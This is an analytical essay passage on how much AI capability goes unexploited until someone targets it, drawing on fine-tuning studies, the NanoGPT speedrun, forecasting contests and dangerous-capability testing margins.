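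Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. But the figures overstate how much general ability was going unused, because more initial training helps with almost everything, whereas a method such as adding a calculator helps with arithmetic. Researchers may also choose tests that suit the methods they invent, and some methods just shift compute from training to use. A gain can also be high because more initial training barely helps on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues used a fitted line to estimate a gain of 1.2 million for one maths model, and they say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

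Chain-of-thought prompting shows that a gain can go unexploited for a while before it becomes standard. Researchers published the technique in 2022, and it usually helped larger models more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in more recent models, perhaps because developers had already begun training models to reason step by step. Reasoning models, which do so without being prompted, arrived in 2024. If the gains from prompting were an early sign of what these models would achieve, developers took about two years to realize them.

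Harness comparisons give more recent figures. In late 2025, Poetiq's harness multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's odds of solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle by 2.6. Judging by how fast those odds were rising with Epoch AI's index, that gain was worth roughly two months of general progress. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 was much wider, so elicitation can still make a large difference to a 2026 model. These are individual cases that people reported because the harness worked, so they are weak evidence about the average gain.

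### Training a model on a task it fails

A model that does no better than guessing may still be close to having an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied four benchmarks on which larger models had already started to improve suddenly: MMLU, GSM8K, and one test each of everyday reasoning and grammar. They used copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. They tested the copies with a few solved examples in the prompt, then again after *fine-tuning*, which here means a short period of extra training on the task.

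Either way, scores stayed flat until a model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain point, and then rose. Fine-tuning moved that point towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with two equations:

score = floor + slope × max(0, E − prediction error)

E = k × (log of the amount of fine-tuning data)^α + C

E is the prediction error at which the score starts to rise. The researchers fitted both equations using only models too weak to do the task from a prompt. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate how good a future model would have to be to do the task without fine-tuning. In some cases they predicted this accurately from models that had used a quarter of the computing power needed, which gives about ten months' warning if training runs grow fivefold a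 year. The test so far has been easy, because the abilities had already appeared in larger models and the researchers could check their answers.

Fine-tuning might teach an ability as well as reveal it, but most of the ability was probably there already. The smallest sets of examples that still moved the threshold often contained only a few hundred problems, which seems too few to teach a model school maths.

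The equal-practice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggests that developers can uncover an ability somewhat early by targeting it, but only once a model's general ability has reached a certain level. For older models, practice gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 17 in beating guessing on MMLU, or about 21 months of growth in training compute. Practice did not help the weakest models.

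### Racing to train a small model

Speed contests show what happens when people start competing on a metric. Older benchmarks for AI hardware made everyone train the same model, so, as *GenAI for Systems* (2026) explains, they gave no one a reason to invent a better algorithm. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), DAWNBench ran from November 2017 to April 2018, and one of its contests timed how long entrants took to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) calls DAWNBench the first contest of this type with many entrants. Unlike in the older benchmarks, entrants could change the model, the training method, the software and the hardware, so a fast time might reflect a clever idea or just more chips.

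The NanoGPT speedrun removes that problem by fixing the hardware. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model until it predicts unseen web text to a set standard. The baseline, Andrej Karpathy's replication of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, took 45 minutes. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the first 21 records, and other accounts cover later ones.

| Date | Record | Main changes since the row above |
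|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better settings and a newer way to encode word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Improvements to Muon and a more modern model design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | Extra connections between layers, and faster attention software |
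| January 2025 | 2.9 min | More changes of the same sort, and less precise arithmetic |
| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | At least 16 changes, each worth about 4 seconds or less |
| March 2026 | 86 s | Many small changes, including to low-level code |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | A learned correction to the attention layers |

The record fell fifteenfold in the first eight months, halving about every two months. It then stayed near three minutes for almost half a year. Since July 2025 it has been halving about every nine months.

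Much of the early gain came from existing methods that nobody had applied to this task. Jordan credits two features to Google's Gemma 2 model and another to a 2024 paper, and one record came from installing a newer version of standard software. Muon was new, although a central step in it uses a mathematical procedure from 1933. The records that came mainly from introducing and improving Muon account for a factor of about 1.6 out of the total of 15.

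The fifteenfold figure overstates how much the whole field had missed, because the contest started from a copy of a 2019 design and developers of larger models were already using some of the newer features. The figure is a good measure of how much one neglected metric can improve when people start to care about it.

Some of the gain transferred to a larger model. By 18 October 2024, the speedrun had cut training time by a factor of about 3.5. Jordan applied that version to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and matched the larger GPT-2 on one test for $233 instead of $576, a factor of 2.5. Developers have since used Muon in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, both far larger models, according to *evidence on ai r d progress from nanogpt*, a summary of an analysis by METR.

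### What was left after the easy gains

A reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* commented that people had thought the contest was saturated after the first fifteenfold gain. The post's author, who did not work in AI and had studied language models for only six months in spare time, found most of the improvements that proved them wrong. One improvement changed the number of certain minor settings from 64 to 56 or 72, which saved about a second and a half for reasons nobody fully understood.

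By 2026, improvements had become hard to find. In a Yale class project described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), three students tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse. In one experiment, they let training adjust a setting in the attention layers, and within 200 steps it had returned to the value already in use, because earlier entrants had tuned it about as well as anyone could.

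The idea that worked added an operation to the attention layers, which let each word draw on the words before it. The students' operation removed the part of the result that only repeated information the model already had about the word itself, and this saved 0.6 seconds. djdumpling's explanation is that an addition only has to be better than having nothing there, while a replacement has to beat a part that people have tuned for months. People can therefore work on a metric for a long time and exhaust the familiar kinds of improvement while leaving others untried.

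### Metrics with decades of work behind them

Matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the work in training a neural network, has been a target since 1969, when Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two grids in fewer steps than the obvious method. His method needs 49 multiplications for four-by-four grids. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 grid sizes, matched the best known method on 38 and beat it on 14.

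Theorists care most about the *exponent*, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the grids. For an n-by-n grid the number of steps grows roughly as n to the power of the exponent. The obvious method has an exponent of 3, and Strassen brought it down to about 2.81. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, list the recent records:

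| Year | Exponent | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |

Even for grids a million numbers wide, the 2026 improvement would save only about 0.2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The researchers' own optimisation method produced 60% of the improvement. It handled 7 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 25,000 for the previous record. AlphaEvolve then refined that method and produced the rest of the improvement.

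Much may be left to find even though the steps have been small. The exponent of matrix multiplication can't go below 2, because any method has to write out n² entries, but nobody knows how close to 2 it can get. Every improvement in the past 40 years has relied on one technique, the laser method. Researchers may be near the limit of that technique, and a different one might bring a large jump.

Google has also long optimised its own computer systems, where small savings are worth a lot of money. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%, but total training time fell by only 1%, which suggests that the operation took up about 5% of it. It sped up low-level code for attention by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says engineers usually leave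 such code alone because compilers have already optimised it heavily.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports bigger improvements for outside users. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a roughly fourfold speed-up. On a power-grid problem, the share of cases where a model found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. A logistics company gained 10.4% on routes it had already heavily optimised.

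The pattern fits the smooth view, with more left to gain where people had worked less. But the evidence is weak, because Google DeepMind chose which successes to announce and doesn't say how much effort had gone into each system beforehand. One result also counts against the smooth view, since AlphaEvolve found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of versions that people had already optimised by conventional means.

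### How fast algorithms improve

These gains can be compared with estimates of *algorithmic progress*, which usually measure how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls as methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a well-known 2024 estimate by Ho and others, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) combined experiments with theory to work out where a decade of gains came from. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of the cost of reaching GPT-2's performance in 2019 and 2026.

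| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power for equal performance, Ho and others (2024) | About 3 times |
| The same, as a range | 2 to 6 times |
| Direct comparison of individual models | Median about 10 times, from 2 to 400 |
| A decade of gains, at the scale of 2023 models | About 2.3 times |
| A decade of gains, at very small scale | Perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 times |
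| Cost of matching GPT-2, including cheaper hardware | About 2.5 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun, first eight months | About 60 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun, February 2025 to May 2026 | About 1.8 times |

The speedrun rates, calculated from the record times above, show how much an estimate can depend on when people started trying. The same task on the same hardware improved 60-fold a year when it was a new target, and later less than twofold a year. Estimates for the whole field average over old and new targets, so they fall in between.

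Direct comparisons also pick out the models that set efficiency records, which pushes the estimate up, and they are unreliable over short periods. Ho and colleagues warn that careless use of the method could turn a fivefold difference over one month into an apparent improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year. They have little data and call the approach quite unreliable. Estimates based on benchmark scores can also count gains from practice for the benchmark as better algorithms, as the equal-practice experiment showed.

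The most important difference may be scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over the decade at 2023 levels of computing power, but perhaps only 20 times for very small training runs. Nearly all the difference comes from the move to transformers from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time) and from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The better balance contributed 3.7 times, and improvements that helped equally at every scale contributed 2.6 times. Dividing the total by both leaves about 350 times for the move to transformers.

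Ngo's argument about late ideas depends on some ideas having a multiplier that grows with computing power, and the transformer appears to be one of them. If nobody had found it until 2023, it would immediately have been worth about a 350-fold increase in computing power, or more than three and a half years of growth at fivefold a year. The growing multiplier also helps explain why Christiano saw no great jump when the transformer did arrive, because training runs were much smaller then and so was its advantage.

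Unexploited gain shrinks with effort, as the smooth view requires, but mainly for familiar kinds of improvement. The evidence from speed contests and old targets supports that part of the view quite well, but it is much less informative about rare ideas like the transformer. Those ideas account for most of the measured progress, and years of tuning the older networks would not have exhausted the gains they offered.

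### What automated search would change

AI agents can now do much of this searching themselves. They have improved quickly since *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), in which agents struggled to reproduce 19 known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

By early 2026, AI systems had begun to set records in the speedrun. *Aster* (2026), a paper by the developers of one of the systems, puts the gains from three of these records at 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. METR (2026) judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. All four records that credited an agent also credited a person.

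Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger trial. The company gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, a version of the contest in which entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Over two weeks the agents made about 10,000 runs, and people intervened about 100 times. The best run took 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

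The agents achieved this mostly by combining methods that people had published, and they fell behind when they didn't check for new ones. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect later tested newer models without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others, but again no run produced a fundamentally new method.

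That makes current agents well suited to finding gains that people have overlooked. They should find the most on metrics that few people have worked on. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports a 1.3-fold speed-up on NanoChat Autoresearch, a newer contest to train a small language model on a fixed budget. That is far more than the gain of about 1% that each AI system made on the speedrun, although some of the gap may come from differences between the systems.

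In the simple model, if widespread automated search by agents cut the average time a gain goes unused from five years to six months, the unused stock would fall from 10 points to 1. The other 9 points would arrive during the changeover. On a task that had been improving by 6 points a year, that is an extra year and a half of progress.

A company could do this on many neglected tasks at about the same time, provided that a program can score the results. Progress on each task would then return to its old rate, with less unexploited capability left for another jump. That rate would rise only if agents also made new ideas available sooner. If one of those ideas were like the transformer, an earlier thorough search of existing methods would not make the resulting jump any smaller, and the larger training runs had become by then, the more the idea would help.

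## What this means for forecasting

Forecasters need to know how large the unused gains are and to guess when somebody will start using them. Their public record on this, which goes back to 2021, is mixed.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants had to predict the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results:

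| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, partly because Hypermind's site limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, said he would probably have given high MATH scores more weight if he could have entered a mixture of several curves. Even so, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the shape of the distribution.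 The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Forecasters probably underestimated progress on MATH mostly because they didn't foresee that a lab would target it. The record came from Minerva, which Google built by training its general language model PaLM further on mathematical papers and web pages. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Minerva also answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, which added almost 17 points. Size mattered much less, since the largest version scored only 7 points more than one with about a ninth as many parameters. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because models were so far from solving it, which may also be why few people had tried.

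Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had resolved a day earlier, when the best score was about 7%, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The MMLU record came from Chinchilla, a general-purpose DeepMind model, so faster general progress is a better explanation for that miss than the benchmark becoming a target. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast, so the forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

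### The olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI system could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The system had to be built before the contest. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gives AI an 8% chance of winning gold in that period and records Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%.

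In the discussion that led to the wager, Yudkowsky thought automated theorem proving could improve a lot with more effort. Christiano agreed that spending a few orders of magnitude more and making the easy improvements could bring huge progress, but he didn't expect that to be enough for gold. He raised his estimate from under 4% after finding in past contests that solving four of the six problems was often enough. He also said it mattered a lot which problems AI companies would attempt, and that he was trying to set aside anything he knew about their plans.

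They scored the wager in bits:

winner's credit = log₂(winner's probability of what happened ÷ loser's probability of it)

If an AI system won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit.

OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Each system solved five of the six problems and missed the hardest. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

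Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the steady scaling of models. He would change his mind less if the system couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also warned that the wager was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment.

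It is hard to tell how much targeting contributed to this result. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) highlights OpenAI's claim that its model was not specific to the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. If so, general progress was faster than Christiano had expected. But a company can train heavily on mathematics without aiming at one contest. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), presents the gold as the latest step in a series of maths tests that take the best human solvers increasingly long, from about 0.1 minutes per problem on GSM8K to 1 minute on MATH, 10 on AIME (an American school contest) and 100 at the olympiad. Developers had been working on tests like these for years, so effort on mathematics as a whole probably also contributed.

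### Later panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on many kinds of question. The superforecasters' first predictions for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. They hadn't foreseen Minerva. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the best score was already 69.6% by June 2023. The AI experts did better, possibly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

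Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), which concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

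A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best result even if models do worse on later sets of problems, so there are several chances for a lucky score. The forecast did miss, but by less than it appears. Unforeseen targeting probably doesn't explain the miss, because everybody knew that developers were working on coding.

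Another survey had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) analyses predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
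| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

OpenAI gave these forecasters some help by announcing o3's scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified while the survey was open. Some forecasters also predicted a high score on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimise for it, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because signs of hacking ability would invite scrutiny. Published scores therefore depend on whether someone chooses to report them, as well as on what models can do.

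### Forecasting two cases

When a metric might become a target, a forecaster can ask how likely that is and then forecast the score separately for each case. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody targets a benchmark within a year. The forecaster expects a score of 70% if they do and 15% if they don't:

average = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 15% = 37%

Neither case predicts a score near 37%. If the standard deviation is 10 points in the targeted case and 6 in the other, the chance of a score between 30% and 45% is less than 1%. A forecaster who reports only the 37% average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, puts more than half of the probability in that range and about 1% above 60%, whereas the two-case forecast puts 34% above 60%. The forecast should therefore state both cases and the probability of each. The 2021 forecast of 12.7% for MATH is a real example of a forecast that fell between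 two cases, since models scored 7% before Minerva and Minerva scored 50.3%.

Steinhardt used something close to this method for his own 2023 forecast. He listed the improvements that Minerva had left untried, such as a better way to choose among its answers. If Google or another large organisation tried to raise the MATH score again, he expected a median gain of 21 points. He then estimated the chance that nothing much would happen by counting past papers. Leading general language models had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year, and he guessed 1.1 a year for major work on mathematics. If papers arrive at random, the chance of none in a year is:

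P(none) = e^(−yearly rate)

That is 18% for general models and 33% for work on mathematics, so the chance of neither happening would be 6% if the two were independent. Steinhardt settled on 12% because the two were probably linked and developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

Steinhardt's final median forecast for MATH was 73%, close to the result of 69.6%. A straight line through the earlier scores would have given 85.1%. He also predicted that gains on MMLU would come mostly from better general models, and GPT-4 then set the record with no extra training for the exam. Two good forecasts are only modest evidence for the method, and he acknowledges mistakes in his reasoning, such as forgetting that later models would train on more text.

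The probability of targeting should change as news arrives. Suppose a sponsor announces a prize for the benchmark, and such announcements are three times as likely in years when somebody targets it. The odds of targeting rise from 2:3 to 2:1, so the probability rises from 40% to 67%. The forecasts of 70% with targeting and 15% without it stay the same, but their weighted average rises to 52%. A rising score can also attract effort. Christiano thought a serious attempt at the olympiad had a reasonable chance of a bronze medal, and that the publicity might then draw in a much larger effort.

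Forecasters also have to state which tools and training count. Shortly after the 2023 forecasts resolved, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the official result. The question writers had meant to rule out calculators, but a reader found no such rule in the published text.

### Where each kind of extrapolation fails

Extending a benchmark's past scores is the simplest way to forecast it, but works badly around the time the benchmark becomes a target. Before Minerva, MATH was little more than a year old and few people had tried to raise the score, so a line through the early results pointed far too low. After Minerva, the line pointed too high because it included a large gain that the next team couldn't repeat. Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier rate, which gave a forecast of 71%. That was a good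 correction, but it relied on his judgement about how much easy improvement remained.

A composite index such as Epoch AI's is steadier because no single benchmark can move it far, so it is a reasonable basis for forecasting when nobody targets the metric. For the same reason, it hides a jump in one ability, and a forecaster still has to work out what an index value means for a particular test. The index can also mislead if developers target many of its benchmarks at once. Individual scores can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives LLaMA-13B, an early open model, a score of about 100, with a range from 90 to 106. That range spans about as many points as the best models have recently gained in a year.

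The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to correct for the gap between benchmarks and real work. For *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario about the next few years, it forecast when AI systems would saturate the RE-Bench benchmark, then added time for each way the benchmark is easier than programming at an AI company. The differences are large; Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and rarely run in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

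This is the best of the three methods for someone who cares about real work, but targeting changes the size of the gap. In the simple model, suppose general ability rises by 4 points a year, and AI needs 8 more points to reach some level on the benchmark and 14 more to do the real job. It reaches the benchmark level in 2 years and can do the job in 3.5, so the gap is 1.5 years. If developers then target the benchmark and gain 6 points on it, half of which transfer to the job, the benchmark level is 0.5 years away and the job is 2.75 years away. The gap is now 2.25 years, so a forecaster who still added 1.5 would predict a date for the job that is 9 months too early.

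The gap can also shrink if developers start to target the real work, so forecasters shouldn't assume that usefulness always lags. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. If it had tripled each year, it would have reached $30.4 billion about five months later than it did, or about fifteen months later if it had doubled each year. Revenue is as much a target as anything else these companies measure, so this is mild evidence against the view that progress on established targets is easy to extrapolate.

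### What this means for takeoff

A steady index is good evidence about abilities that developers already work on, but much weaker evidence about an important ability that nobody has found a good way to train. In AI research, the clearest candidate for such an ability is deciding what to study.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that, within two years, developers find a quick and reliable way to mark research plans. If they do, AI research would go 3 times as fast as it does without AI, and otherwise 1.5 times as fast. The probability-weighted average speedup is 1.8 times. A government that prepared for 1.8 would be slightly overprepared in four cases out of five and badly underprepared in the fifth. It would do better to plan mainly for the likelier case and decide in advance what it would do if the faster one happens.

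Christiano's argument suggests that the 20% is too high. Developers badly want better research plans, so he would expect them to find partial ways of grading plans first, each bringing a modest gain. Ngo would consider a surprise more likely. This disagreement is about what people will try and how soon it will work, and past scores are little help in predicting either. Spending, hiring and purchases of training tasks would be better early signs, but companies disclose little about the tasks they buy.

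### How much warning a low score gives

The same problem arises when developers test for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody to make a biological weapon. A low score may mean that a model is far from having the ability, or only that nobody has trained it for such tasks. In the simple model:

warning time = (distance to the dangerous level − gain that training could quickly add) ÷ yearly rise in general ability

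Suppose a score of 50% on some test marks the dangerous level, and a model scores 5%. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, the model's ability is 6 points below that level. If general ability rises by 4 points a year and nobody trains for the task, the developer has 18 months before the model reaches it. If a few weeks of training could add 4 points, the developer has 6 months, and if training could add all 6, it has only as long as the training takes.

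To keep six months of warning against a 6-point gain, the developer would have to act when the model was still 8 points short. The model would then score about 2%, or one right answer on a 50-question test. A model 14 points short would score about zero, and such a small test couldn't reliably distinguish the two, so the score alone gives poor warning. A developer learns more by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and testing it again, since fine-tuning experiments have revealed abilities that didn't show up with prompting.

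Companies' safety frameworks allow for this mainly by testing often and acting early. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold rise in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective computing power and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also added early-warning tests with a safety buffer, designed to give a warning before a model reached the dangerous level. Both companies have since revised these documents.

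Testing every three months seems reasonable, because the burst of progress in the 2024 ARC contest took about five months. Testing only at each fourfold increase in computing power is more likely to miss a jump. Many single methods for improving a finished model have been worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so one discovery between tests could add more progress than the fourfold increase itself.

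Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings support leaving some margin. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated several kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. At the start of 2025, the median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI analysed gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high that year, and it did. Many respondents had correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats, but they had also doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. They were less surprised when the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy rose from low to medium, which they had given chances of 60% and 65%.

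### When a margin overstates the risk

One good argument against wide margins is that training for a danger test can raise the score without making the model much more dangerous, just as practice for other benchmarks often transfers only partly. To check for this, evaluators can train the model on one set of tasks and test it on another that differs in format and source. Even then, a written test leaves out much of what an attacker has to do, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory.

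Adding a separate margin for each uncertainty can also make an evaluator much more cautious than intended. Suppose an evaluator is unsure about better prompting, better tools and further training, and adds a margin for each that would be large enough nine times out of ten. If the three uncertainties are independent, equally large and follow bell curves, the combined margin is large enough about 99 times out of 100. A developer might then withhold a useful model, or raise so many false alarms that its staff stop taking them seriously. Estimating the total gain directly, by trying the best available methods together, avoids this problem and shows whether the methods overlap.

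The width of the margin should depend a lot on who can train the model later. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anybody with enough skill and computing power can keep improving it, and the company can't take it back, so the margin has to cover methods that people may discover years later. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can use a smaller margin, because it can retest the model when a new method appears and restrict access if necessary. This assumes that nobody steals the parameters and that the company does retest.
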